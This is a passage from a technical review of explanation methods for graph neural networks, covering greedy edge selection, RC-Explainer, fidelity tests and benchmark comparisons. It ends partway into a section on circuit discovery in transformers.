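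*Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016) proves that γ stays above zero for feature selection in statistical models whose objective is sufficiently curved and smooth. The outputs of a trained GNN on masked graphs are not guaranteed to meet any such condition. They can also fall when an edge is added, since some edges count against the predicted class. *Weakly Submodular Function Maximization Using Local Submodularity Ratio* (2020) extends the theory to functions that can fall, but it retains only some of the guarantees, and these apply to a randomized version of the greedy rule.

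Computing γ to find out whether greedy choice is safe would defeat the purpose of using a greedy algorithm. *Performance guarantees of forward and reverse greedy algorithms* (2021) describes a less demanding ratio that concerns only the greedy algorithm's run, but even this may require checking roughly as many inequalities as there are sets of the chosen size. To choose four of 31 edges, one could search all 31,465 sets instead.

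The guarantees above also depend on the number of edges being the only limit. Someone who wants to avoid duplicates might add a rule such as "at most one edge from each group", and Zhang and colleagues show that such rules can make greedy choice perform much worse. In one of their examples, each group contains a bad element that always adds 1 and a good element that adds nothing until certain auxiliary elements are present. Greedy choice takes all the bad elements first, which rules out the good ones. With 100 groups, 10,000 auxiliary elements and a ratio of at least 1/2, it ends with a value of 199, when about 5,025 was possible. With only a size limit, the same ratio would guarantee at least 39% of the best possible value.

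The nitro group is a poor test of whether adding one edge at a time finds edges that work together. Wang and colleagues report more than twice the probability for one N=O bond alone as for the nitrogen–carbon bond, so the greedy rule would select the N=O bond over the nitrogen–carbon bond even if bonds never interacted.

### How RC-Explainer learns which edge to add

Wang and colleagues argue against running causal screening directly because it explains each graph from scratch, without learning patterns that recur across a class, and takes too many queries on large graphs. Their RC-Explainer instead trains a second network to choose the edges by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards. RCExplainer is a different method that produces counterfactual explanations, although some papers spell the two names the same way.

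The state is the set of edges chosen so far, initially empty, and an action adds one of the remaining edges. The reward is the causal screening score A(e | S), plus 1 if the network assigns the enlarged subgraph to the explained class and minus 1 otherwise.

The part that chooses actions, called the policy network, works in four steps:

1. A GNN computes a representation of every node in the full graph.
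2. For each remaining edge, a small neural network combines the representations of the edge's two ends, along with any features of the edge itself.
3. Another small network, with separate weights for each class, takes this result and a representation of the current subgraph and gives the edge a score.
4. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Because the score depends on the current subgraph, the policy can in principle learn that an edge becomes valuable once another edge it works with is present. The policy learns from all the training graphs and can then explain new graphs without running the explained network on every candidate. The explained network stays fixed.

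A simpler way to reduce the number of queries would be to test only some of the candidates at each step. *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017) uses the submodularity ratio to prove bounds for a randomized greedy algorithm and for one that divides the work among machines. Wang and colleagues do not compare RC-Explainer with either algorithm or with plain causal screening.

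### Does the training reward planning ahead?

The scores along a sequence of edges have a useful property. If S₁, S₂, …, S_K are the successive subgraphs, each step's score is p(G) times the increase in log p, so the intermediate terms cancel and the total is

p(G) × log [p(S_K) / p(∅)].

This total depends only on the final subgraph, so training a policy to maximize it would not penalize an edge that helps only later. The extra 1 or −1, however, does not cancel but adds up from step to step, which favours sequences that reach the right class early.

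To see the effect in Example 1, add 0.05 to every output so that all the logarithms exist, and suppose that the network predicts the class whenever its probability exceeds 0.5. The full graph then has a probability of 0.95. With natural logarithms, the rewards are:

| Sequence | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2.44 + 1 = 3.44 | 2.44 |
| c, then a | 1.85 − 1 = 0.85 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.15 |

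The total is higher for a and b, but the first reward is higher for c. What the policy learns depends on whether the training uses the total or the first reward.

Wang and colleagues train the policy with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to a weight. Normally, the weight includes the rewards that follow the action. Once the policy has learned to follow a with b, the first pick a would get a weight of 2.44. But the objective printed in the paper is the average of

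R(S, e) × log P(e | S),

where P is the policy's probability of choosing e, and R is the reward for that step alone. Under this formula, a gets a weight of −1 as a first pick and c gets 0.85. The policy would learn to imitate the greedy rule, including its mistake in Example 1, although Wang and colleagues say that they optimize the rewards of whole sequences.

The released code may differ from the printed formula, but apparently not in a way that helps the policy plan ahead. *Reinforced Causal Explainer for GNN论文笔记*, a set of reading notes in Chinese, reproduces parts of the code. In that copy, the reward uses the log-probabilities themselves, summed over all classes, instead of the increase for one class. It then adds 0.97 times the reward from the previous step. Planning ahead would require passing later rewards back to earlier actions, but this term carries past rewards forward. When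 the policy chooses the second edge, the previous reward is the same for every candidate, so it cannot guide the choice. The first edge still gets no credit for the later gains it makes possible. If the copy is accurate, RC-Explainer learns a fast approximation to greedy choice.

### How well RC-Explainer performed

Wang and colleagues tested RC-Explainer on molecules from Mutagenicity, Reddit discussion networks with five topics, and graphs from Visual Genome, which describe the objects in a photograph and their relations. Their main measure is a keep test, which counts how often the model predicts the same class from the explanatory subgraph alone as from the full graph. The table shows the results for subgraphs with 10% of the edges, the average over subgraph sizes from 10% to 100%, and the time per graph.

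| Dataset | Average edges kept at 10% | RC-Explainer, 10% | Best other method, 10% | RC-Explainer, average | Best other method, average | RC-Explainer, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | about 4 of 31 | 0.986 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.899 | 0.68 |
| Reddit | about 60 of 595 | 0.472 | 0.300 | 0.521 | 0.439 | 23.8 |
| Visual Genome | about 2 of 18 | 0.976 | 0.894 | 0.901 | 0.917 | 0.34 |

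RC-Explainer was clearly ahead with small explanations. On Visual Genome, the gradient method Grad-CAM had a slightly better average, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the objects matter more there than the edges. On Reddit, RC-Explainer's subgraphs got the right class less than half the time at 10%. The paper's text gives its Reddit average as 0.901, but that is the Visual Genome figure, and the table gives 0.521. *CastX*, a later paper by Yu, Chen and colleagues, supports the table, with measured averages of 0.91, 0.53 and 0.84 for RC-Explainer on the three datasets.

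On molecules, RC-Explainer was faster than GNNExplainer, which took 2.57 seconds, but PGExplainer took only 0.026 seconds. On Reddit, RC-Explainer took 11 times as long as GNNExplainer because it scores hundreds of candidate edges at every step.

The results show that RC-Explainer finds small subgraphs that preserve the predicted class, but they are weaker evidence that it finds coalitions. Its training reward includes a bonus for the same property the keep test measures, which most of the other methods do not optimize directly. None of the experiments removes the policy's access to the current subgraph to measure how much that information contributes. The comparison also omits SubgraphX, the closest competitor that scores edges or nodes jointly, although the paper discusses it.

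In one example, RC-Explainer explained a molecule with two nitro groups by first picking one N=O bond from each group and then completing both. The other methods found at most one group. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that RC-Explainer detects coalitions. But if the policy followed its reward, adding a bond from the second group raised the probability at least as much as completing the first group would have. The order is therefore not evidence that the two bonds within a group depend on each other.

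The failure cases come from Visual Genome. For a surfing scene, RC-Explainer first picked the relation "surfboard on water", which was nearly enough to recover the prediction. With a larger budget it added "footprint on sand", a relation that often occurs in such scenes but is not connected to the first. Accuracy on this dataset dropped steeply between 10% and 20% of the edges. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to out-of-distribution inputs. The fixed budget also contributes, because it forces the method to add edges even when every candidate lowers the output. Stopping early would help here, but in Example 1 it would prevent a and b from being added.

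RC-Explainer did less well on two other checks, which test whether explanations of the same graph differ for different classes and whether explanations change when the network's weights are random. It ranked between first and fourth among the seven methods on both, depending on the dataset. Wang and colleagues observe that it picks edges at random once it has added the influential ones, which makes the later part of its ranking uninformative.

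### Scoring additions by their interactions

Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GISExplainer*, keep the step-by-step procedure but replace the score. Their method explains predictions about single nodes. It starts at the target node, considers only edges that touch the current subgraph, and adds the one that most increases

T(S) = Σ |B(A)|, summed over every group A of two or more edges in S.

B(A) is the Shapley value of the group treated as one player, minus the sum of its members' Shapley values when the other members are absent. For a pair, this equals the Shapley interaction index. In Example 1, the index is 0.6 for a and b, −0.3 for c and d, and 0 for the mixed pairs. The search stops when no candidates are left or when the last addition lowered T.

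This score does not help choose the first edge. A single edge contains no groups of two or more, so T is 0 for every first pick. If the search happens to start with a, it will add b next, but causal screening would do the same from there, since b raises the output by 0.6 and c by only 0.3.

Taking the absolute value can also make the search pick redundant edges. Xian and colleagues use it so that an explanation can include groups with negative effects as well as positive ones, but redundancy can also make an interaction negative, as with c and d. If the search starts with c, T is 0.3 after adding d and 0 after adding a or b, so the search picks d, which duplicates c. In Example 2, a search that starts with p picks q for the same reason. Edge r interacts with no other edge, so it never raises T, however much it adds to the output.

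GISExplainer nevertheless did well on the removal test. For a two-layer network on Cora, deleting its explanation lowered the predicted probability by 18.2 points, compared with 12.2 for PGM-Explainer and 9.2 for SubgraphX. On PubMed, the drops were 19.6, 10.5 and 7.6. SubgraphX kept fewer edges in both cases, but GISExplainer also did better when Xian and colleagues compared the methods at several explanation sizes. They used only 20 nodes per dataset and did not test RC-Explainer. A score that favours duplicates also has an advantage on the removal test, as Example 2 showed.

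The search is slow because the number of groups can double with each edge added to the subgraph. With M candidates and Q edges, the work grows as M × 2^Q. Ignoring disconnected groups cuts the running time by about 90%. Even so, in a test on five nodes, explanations took an average of 3,154 seconds on Cora and 6,420 seconds on PubMed. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that their search can end in a local optimum, a subgraph that no single step improves although a better one exists.

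### Looking further ahead

The most direct remedy is beam search, which keeps several partial explanations at each step. In Example 1, keeping the best two after the first step does not help, because those are c and d. Keeping the best three also retains either a or b, and the second step then finds the pair. In a larger graph, beam search would still lose an edge that has an effect only in combination with another whenever enough other edges have even a small effect on their own.

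RC-Explainer's appendix lists beam widths from 2 to 16, and the reading notes show a training loss averaged over a beam. Training with a beam could expose the policy to more sequences. But the test code in the notes adds one edge at each step without keeping alternatives, so the beam would not correct a poor first pick at test time.

Another remedy is to add two edges at a time. This finds any synergistic pair at once, but not a group such as x, y and z in Example 3, where every pair has an output of 0. Adding three at a time would find that group, but the first step alone would take 4,495 queries in a molecule with 31 edges.

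An explainer can also work backwards, starting from the full graph and repeatedly deleting the edge whose loss matters least. In Example 1, it deletes c or d at no cost, then the other one at a cost of 0.3, and keeps a and b. The table compares the remedies:

| Procedure | Output of two edges, Example 1 | Output of two edges, Example 2 | Queries for 4 of 31 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edge at a time | 0.3 | 0.7 | 118 |
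| Beam of three | 0.6 | 0.7 | at most 292 |
| Two edges at a time | 0.6 | 0.7 | 871 |
| Backward deletion | 0.6 | 0.7 | 486 |

Backward deletion fails when several edges together can replace a single edge. Suppose the output is 1 if edge s is present or if t and u are both present, and t and u each add another 0.01. In the full graph, deleting s doesn't change the output, because t and u replace it, while deleting t or u lowers the output by 0.01, so backward deletion removes s first. If the explanation may contain only one edge, it ends with t or u and an output of 0.01. Adding one edge at a time would pick s first, giving an output of 1.

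Yu and colleagues' method, CastX, uses reinforcement learning to learn which edges to delete. They point out that greedy deletion ignores how each choice affects later steps, so their training objective weights each deletion by its own reward plus a discounted sum of the next few rewards. RC-Explainer's printed formula lacks this discounted sum. CastX also averages each edge's effect over randomly altered versions of the graph, so one unusual input has less influence.

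In its last step, CastX tests each edge for statistical significance and removes those whose effect could be due to chance. Because it tests each edge separately, this step could remove both of two redundant edges, such as c and d, even if the earlier steps handled them correctly.

On the keep test, CastX averaged 0.95 on Mutagenicity, 0.55 on Reddit and 0.92 on Visual Genome, ahead of RC-Explainer on all three. A version that, like RC-Explainer, measures effects only on the original graph scored 0.93, 0.52 and 0.90. It differs from RC-Explainer mainly because it deletes edges instead of adding them and counts later rewards. The two methods score nearly the same on Mutagenicity and Reddit, so these changes may matter little there, or the keep test may rarely depend on the synergy that a greedy first step misses.

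## Which approach gives the more faithful explanation for its cost?

The answer depends on how one measures faithfulness, and the published results are hard to compare because Wang and colleagues used different tests from those used for SubgraphX. In the fullest comparison on shared networks, which covered ten datasets, SubgraphX was the slowest method. It used on average about 50 times as many queries as MAGE, and its explanations scored lower.

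### The tests and how they conflict

Most papers use some of these four measures for an explanatory subgraph S:

- The removal test deletes S and measures the drop in output, v(all) − v(rest). A larger drop is better.
- The keep test gives the network only S and measures the drop v(all) − v(S). A smaller drop is better. Wang and colleagues instead count how often the predicted class stays the same.
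- Sparsity is the fraction of the graph that the explanation leaves out, 1 − |S|/|G|.
- Agreement with a planted motif compares S with the part of the graph that is known to determine the label.

Papers often call the removal drop Fidelity+ and the keep drop Fidelity−, but they use other names inconsistently. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) gives "sufficiency" as another name for Fidelity+, while *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) uses that word for the keep test.

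The small examples from earlier sections show how the two tests can disagree:

| Explanation | Output when kept alone | Keep-test drop | Removal-test drop | Removal drop minus keep drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and r (Example 2) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| p and q (Example 2) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| a and b (Example 1) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| a and c (Example 1) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

In Example 2, p and r together score higher on the keep test, while the duplicates p and q score higher on the removal test, as noted in the discussion of GNNShap.

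Synergy causes a different problem. In Example 1, a and b work only together, so removing either one eliminates their joint effect. Removing a and c lowers the output by 0.6, as much as removing a and b. Only the keep test shows that a and c are a poor explanation.

Both problems come from interactions between S and the rest of the graph. The removal drop minus what S adds to an empty graph is

v(all) − v(rest) − v(S) + v(∅),

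which is the interaction formula with S and the rest of the graph as its two players. It is −0.5 for p and r, 0.3 for a and c, and 0 for the other two pairs. A paper that reports both tests and v(∅) therefore also reveals how strongly the explanation interacts with what it leaves out.

Many researchers subtract the keep drop from the removal drop to get one number, but this still ranks p and q above p and r. So does the characterization score, which *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes as a weighted harmonic mean of the removal drop and one minus the keep drop. With equal weights, p and q score 0.62, while p and r score 0.33. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) also warns that fidelity measures can favour redundant explanations, and relies mainly on agreement with human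 annotations instead.

RC-Explainer's 0.986 on the keep test and SubgraphX's 0.55 on the removal test cannot be compared directly, because each test favours the method whose developers reported it. The two papers also used different datasets and networks, and RC-Explainer selects edges while SubgraphX selects nodes.

### Why the size of the explanation matters

An explanation that contains the whole graph gets a high combined score, because keeping every edge preserves the prediction and removing every edge destroys it. In Example 2 it scores 0.7, more than any pair of edges. Comparisons therefore need to hold sparsity fixed or at least report it.

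Chen and colleagues did not hold it fixed for their own method, SeeExplainer, when they compared it with six others on ten datasets. SeeExplainer had the highest combined score on every dataset with both networks they tested. On Mutagenicity with a graph isomorphism network (GIN), SeeExplainer scored 0.79 and EiG-Search scored 0.56. The comparison did not include SubgraphX or any Shapley method.

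SeeExplainer divides the graph into clusters using only its structure. It then deletes each cluster, and each edge between clusters, and keeps those whose deletion lowers the output by more than the average for a single edge. A cluster with several edges can easily exceed that average, so the explanations may be large. Chen and colleagues averaged the scores over sparsity levels from 50% to 90%, but SeeExplainer's score was nearly the same at every level, apparently because it does not apply the size limit. Some of its lead could therefore come from returning larger subgraphs.

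They also see evidence of synergy in the GIN results, where clusters and connecting edges together scored more than the sum of their separate scores on 7 of the 10 datasets. However, the combined score can exceed that sum without any interaction. If a graph has two edges that each add 0.5, each edge alone scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while both together score 1.

### Graphs unlike the training data

Both tests run the network on incomplete graphs. A keep test with 10% of a molecule's edges leaves about 4 of 31 bonds, so a change in output may reflect the strange input rather than a gap in the explanation. The removal test has the same problem when the explanation is large.

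*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) argues that this shift can make the usual measures fail, and proposes a randomized version. As Bui and colleagues define it, the removal test deletes each node of S with probability α instead of deleting them all. The keep test keeps all of S and keeps each other node with probability 1 − α. Both tests average the output over the random choices, and α = 1 gives the ordinary tests.

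In their tests on sentences, Bui and colleagues set α to 0.8 and used explanations with 30% of the nodes. The keep test then ran on graphs with an average of 44% of the nodes instead of 30%, and the removal test on graphs with 76% instead of 70%. These graphs are somewhat closer to the original graphs, but the keep test still discards more than half the nodes.

Randomizing also changes how the tests treat redundancy. Applied to the edges of Example 2 with α = 0.8, the measure gives these results:

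| Explanation | Average removal drop | Average keep drop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and r | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| p and q | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The two pairs tie because the randomized removal test deletes both p and q only 64% of the time. With a lower α, p and r would score better, and with a higher α, p and q would. So α both corrects for strange inputs and determines how much including duplicates improves the score.

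Bui and colleagues reported the measure with and without randomization for three networks on two sentence datasets. MAGE came first in all six cases on both versions, but randomization changed the order of the other methods in three. For a graph convolutional network (GCN) on the Twitter dataset, for example, SAME moved ahead of GStarX.

Other repairs change the network. According to Di Mauro and colleagues, GInX-Eval retrains it on perturbed graphs so they are no longer unfamiliar. *F-Fidelity* (2024) uses fine-tuning. But the evaluated network is then not quite the one that needed explaining. Suppose two edges carry the same information in the data, but the original network uses only one. Deleting that edge changes the original prediction, but a retrained network could learn to use the other edge, which would make the deleted one look unimportant.

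More recent papers have not agreed on a standard. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* leaves sparsity out of its framework because rewarding short explanations can lead a method to omit critical features. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes judging explanations by how well they support generalization to new kinds of data. Di Mauro and colleagues cite 2026 work that constructs high-scoring explanations that don't explain the model.

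### Two ways to remove an edge

"Removing an edge" can mean deleting it from the graph, which makes the network recompute everything that depends on the graph's structure, such as the number of neighbours. It can also mean keeping the edge and setting its message to zero.

Suppose a model's output is the average of the messages a node receives from two neighbours, and each message is 1. If the evaluator deletes one edge, the output is still 1. Either edge alone gives the same output as both together, so their interaction is −1, which looks like perfect redundancy. If the evaluator sets one message to zero instead, the output falls to 0.5. Each edge alone then gives half the output of both together, so their interaction is 0.

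Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree for networks like GIN, which add up messages without rescaling them. The methods can disagree for a GCN, which scales messages by the number of neighbours, and for GATv2, which weights them by attention.

To measure the effect on explanations, they ranked edges with integrated gradients, which adds up the output's gradient as the edges go from absent to present. They made one ranking for each kind of removal and evaluated each ranking under both kinds. They trained networks with two to five layers, using ten random seeds for each.

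In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, how the two rankings compared depended on how the evaluator removed edges. In nine of those, each ranking did better than the other when the evaluator removed edges the way that ranking's explainer had. Fixed rankings from GNNExplainer also scored differently under the two kinds of removal in 7 of the 11 combinations. An explainer can therefore gain an advantage just because its developers evaluate it with the kind of removal it uses internally.

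Scores also depend on the output scale. For a GCN on the synthetic dataset BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's ranking scored higher with zeroed messages than with deleted edges when measured on logits, but lower when measured on probabilities.

### The fullest comparison

Bui and colleagues compared MAGE with SubgraphX, SAME, GStarX and several other explainers on ten datasets. The table shows their results for a GCN that classifies sentences by sentiment. The score is the removal drop minus the keep drop, and the explanations contain 30% of the words.

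| Method | GraphSST2, score | GraphSST2, randomized score | GraphSST2, queries | Twitter, score | Twitter, randomized score | Twitter, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.253 | 0.169 | uses gradients | 0.363 | 0.268 | uses gradients |
| SubgraphX | 0.225 | 0.141 | 255,000 | 0.320 | 0.238 | 312,000 |
| SAME | 0.216 | 0.141 | 24,000 | 0.397 | 0.293 | 31,000 |
| GStarX | 0.273 | 0.161 | 17,000 | 0.425 | 0.276 | 20,000 |
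| MAGE | 0.337 | 0.200 | 2,000 | 0.471 | 0.317 | 3,000 |

MAGE had the best scores and needed the fewest queries. Grad-CAM, which needs only the network's activations and gradients, beat SubgraphX on both datasets, so more computation did not necessarily give a more faithful explanation. With GIN on GraphSST2, though, SubgraphX almost matched MAGE, scoring 0.307 to MAGE's 0.309.

Some of these sentences are short enough for an exact search. GraphSST2 sentences average about ten words, and there are only 120 ways to choose three words from ten. Running both tests on every choice would take about 240 queries and would be certain to find the best three-word explanation. Longer sentences need many more queries, but for an average one, all the query-based methods seem to use more than necessary.

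Bui and colleagues measured how well each method recovered chemical groups in molecules. Nitro and amino groups count as the correct explanation in the Mutagenic dataset, as do benzene rings in the Benzene dataset. The score is adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

| Method | Mutagenic, GIN | Mutagenic, GCN | Benzene, GIN | Benzene, GCN | Queries, Mutagenic | Queries, Benzene |
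|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.001 | 0.423 | 0.789 | 0.669 | uses gradients | uses gradients |
| SubgraphX | 0.595 | 0.672 | 0.731 | 0.326 | 258,000 | 19,000 |
| SAME | 0.480 | 0.787 | 0.617 | 0.109 | 27,000 | 28,000 |
| GStarX | −0.018 | 0.003 | 0.122 | 0.049 | 28,000 | 23,000 |
| MAGE | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.917 | 0.584 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

MAGE recovered the groups almost perfectly on Mutagenic, but Grad-CAM did better on Benzene with the GCN. In a separate test, EdgeSHAPer, which gives each bond a Shapley value, scored 0.70 on Mutagenic and 0.37 on Benzene. The other methods' scores in that test match the GIN columns above, so EdgeSHAPer apparently beat both tree-search methods, SubgraphX and SAME, on Mutagenic.

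The methods differ less in running time than in query counts. On Mutagenic, SubgraphX used about 86 times as many queries as MAGE but took 13 times as long, 64 seconds per molecule compared with 4.9. MAGE also spends time finding connected parts and solving an optimization problem. On Benzene, the times were nearly the same, 4.4 and 3.6 seconds. MAGE lost its advantage over GStarX on larger, denser graphs made from images of digits, using 128,000 queries compared with GStarX's 72,000.

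MAGE's lead warrants some caution. Its developers ran the comparison, and they set the number of motifs and the total number of nodes to match the correct answer. They gave the other methods the same information, but SubgraphX returns a single connected piece, so it could not use the fact that a molecule has two separate nitro groups. A user explaining a new prediction would not have this information. The sentence datasets have no correct answers to take sizes from, so this problem does not affect those results.

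The way nodes are removed may also favour MAGE. Bui and colleagues define the network's output for a set of nodes as its output on just those nodes and the edges between them, and MAGE computes its scores the same way. SubgraphX sets the features of missing nodes to zero but keeps their edges. The results of Di Mauro and colleagues suggest that such a mismatch can change rankings, although they studied edges rather than nodes, and different explainers.

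An explanation can also match a known motif without being faithful. A network that separates houses from cycles could detect only houses and classify every other graph as a cycle. An explainer that highlighted the cycle would then match the planted answer but misdescribe the network. The scoring also counts each connected piece as a separate motif. In an earlier example, GStarX selected only the oxygen atoms. That explanation would score poorly even if the network depended only on those atoms.

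The same ambiguity appears in an image of the digit 8. The other explainers scored well on the removal test but highlighted regions that did not look like an 8, while MAGE highlighted the bright pixels. Bui and colleagues conclude that the removal test rewards strange inputs. That is plausible, but the network could also be relying on regions a person would not choose.

### Comparisons by people without a method to promote

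Patel and Ganguly tested three explainers, GNNShap, GNNExplainer and Grad-CAM, on three networks that classify particle jets. They did not include a subgraph search or a step-by-step method. They conclude that no explainer is best for every network. They judged GNNShap most informative for Particle Transformer and LundNet, and Grad-CAM most informative for ParticleNet.

This conclusion rests mainly on the explanations' agreement with known physics. For example, an average of the particle emissions' properties, weighted by GNNShap's scores for Particle Transformer, was compared with a standard measure of whether a jet has two cores. The correlation reached 0.65 for jets from Higgs bosons. This is good evidence that the explanation picks out something physically meaningful, but it does not show how accurately the explanation describes the network.

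In Patel and Ganguly's removal tests with GNNShap on Particle Transformer, deleting the important edges usually destroyed the prediction for jets from Higgs bosons and top quarks, but changed almost nothing for ordinary jets, which come from a single light quark or gluon. They explain that the network identifies ordinary jets by a pattern spread over the whole graph and by the absence of any single hard splitting, so no small subgraph is decisive.

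A low removal score can mean either that the explainer failed or that the prediction has no small explanation. One suggested way to tell these apart is to also delete random subsets of edges of the same size. If the chosen edges matter no more than random ones, the evidence is probably spread out. This control is not conclusive by itself, because an explainer that picked the wrong edges would give the same result. A second explainer, or an exact search on a small graph, could help rule that out.

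B-XAIC, the chemical benchmark on which EdgeSHAPer did poorly, provides another warning against assuming that Shapley scores are best.

### Step-by-step methods against the others

There is less direct evidence on step-by-step construction. Wang and colleagues did not test RC-Explainer against SubgraphX or a Shapley method. GISExplainer did better than SubgraphX on the removal test, but the comparison covered only 20 nodes per dataset.

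Lu and colleagues compared SubgraphX with RG-Explainer, another method that uses reinforcement learning to produce subgraphs. Both had lower fidelity than EiG-Search, and RG-Explainer was by far the faster of the two on Mutagenicity once trained:

| Method | Training | Time per molecule |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | none | 420 s |
| RG-Explainer | 6,360 s | 0.03 s |
| EiG-Search | none | 0.14 s |

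Training RG-Explainer takes about as long as explaining 15 molecules with SubgraphX, so it soon saves time compared with that slow search. It would save time compared with EiG-Search only after about 58,000 molecules, far more than the 4,337 in the Mutagenicity dataset. The RCExplainer in the same comparison is the counterfactual method, not the one by Wang and colleagues.

A fair test of the three families would run them on the same trained networks with explanations of the same size, and report both the keep test and the removal test. It should include graphs where exact scores are available and where the network is known to use redundant or synergistic edges. None of the comparisons above meets all of these conditions.

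### What to use at each level of cost

For a molecule with about 30 bonds, two methods work well with only a hundred or so queries. Adding one edge at a time is better for finding a small subgraph that preserves the prediction, while deleting each edge in turn is better for finding synergistic pairs. Running both still takes few queries, and edges that rank high in only one of them probably interact with other edges.

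Several thousand queries are enough to compute exact interaction scores for some networks. GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 queries for a 30-atom molecule, about 3% of SubgraphX's average on Mutagenic. A user can also calculate the keep and removal tests for any subgraph of atoms from the Möbius interactions it returns, without running the network again. SubgraphX is therefore hard to justify for small molecules, provided that the network has few layers and a linear output layer and that masking features is an acceptable way to remove atoms.

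For larger graphs or other networks, MAGE has the strongest evidence among the methods that score groups, though the reservations above still apply. The table shows roughly how much computation the methods need for a molecule of about 30 atoms.

| Approach | Queries | What it can miss under synergy | What it can miss under redundancy | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for single edges (EdgeSHAPer) | 6,200 | That two high-scoring edges need each other | Splits credit among duplicates, so a ranking may select several copies or none | Dividing credit for a prediction |
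| Exact interaction scores (GraphSHAP-IQ) | 7,693 in one case | Nothing at full order; low orders spread large groups over pairs | Nothing at full order, but the user has to interpret negative scores | Finding out which parts interact |
| Sampled pair scores (MAGE) | 3,000 | Groups of three or more appear only as pairs | Ignores negative scores at the setting used in the tests | Finding several separate motifs |
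| Tree search (SubgraphX, SAME) | 27,000 to 258,000 | Partners that are far apart or dropped early | Tends to include every duplicate | Finding a fragment whose removal changes the prediction |
| Deleting each edge, then choosing a size (EiG-Search) | 90 | Which of the high-ranking edges belong together | Duplicates hide each other and rank too low | A quick first explanation |
| Adding one edge at a time (causal screening) | 118 for four edges | Pairs in which neither edge helps alone | Leaves out duplicates, so the user does not learn that a substitute exists | Finding a small subgraph that preserves the prediction |

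## Do the same difficulties arise for edges inside a transformer?

Yes, and there are far more edges to choose from. Researchers who study transformers, the networks behind current language models, also look for a small set of edges that accounts for what the model does. These edges belong to the model rather than to its input, but redundancy and synergy cause the same difficulties for their methods.

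A transformer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each position separately. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) explains that each component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components. We can therefore draw the computation as a graph with an edge from every component to every later one. The message on an edge is what the earlier component contributes to the later one's input.

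A circuit is a small part of this graph that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. It covers a set of similar prompts, while the GNN explanations above each cover one prediction. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and a circuit for this task should do the same for other start years.

To remove an edge, researchers usually patch it. They run the model on a contrasting ("corrupted") prompt and save the message each edge carries. They then run the model on the original ("clean") prompt, replacing the edge's normal message with the saved one. For the war example, the corrupted prompt could start the war in 1501, which makes almost any ending valid. In the earlier notation, v(S) is the model's performance when the edges in S carry their normal messages and all the others carry corrupted ones. A common measure of performance is the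 logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

Patching partly addresses the out-of-distribution problem, because every message comes from a real run of the model. But it mixes messages from two prompts, and the model might never produce that combination in a single run.

### Scoring, pruning and learning a mask

The main methods correspond roughly to the three families. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge, like the Shapley methods. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works step by step, but deletes edges instead of adding them. Mask learning looks for a whole set of edges at once, like subgraph search, but uses gradient descent instead of a tree search.

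EAP estimates the effect of patching each edge without actually patching it. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give the estimate for an edge from u to w as

(z*(u) − z(u)) · ∇M(w),

where z(u) is the output of u on the clean prompt, z*(u) is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇M(w) is the gradient of the performance measure with respect to w's input. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), gradient estimates of this kind take only two forward passes and one backward pass.

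*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which starts with the full graph and works back from the output, patching one edge at a time. If patching an edge changes the model's output distribution by less than a threshold, the edge stays patched. On the task about years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

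ACDC tests each edge only once. The backward deletion described earlier could take about 512 million tests on the same graph, because it searches for the least harmful edge at every step. But with a single pass, ACDC's result can depend on the order of the tests. Small losses can also add up, since the threshold applies to each removal separately.

Mask learning gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its clean and corrupted messages. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to preserve the model's behaviour, usually with a penalty for keeping edges. GNNExplainer learns a similar mask over the edges of an input graph.

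As with GNNs, the results depend on how one removes an edge. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two small transformers that implement known programs. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced messages with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with messages from corrupted prompts. On a task about completing Python documentation, zeros worked much worse than messages from corrupted prompts, giving a circuit that had more edges (177 versus 98) and matched the model less closely.

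### What happens to redundant and synergistic pairs

Two small functions show how the methods differ. Let x and y be the messages on two edges, each equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. ReLU is a common function in neural networks that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Conmy and colleagues use

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

as an example of an OR gate, whose output is 1 if either message is 1. The function ReLU(x + y − 1) is an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both are.

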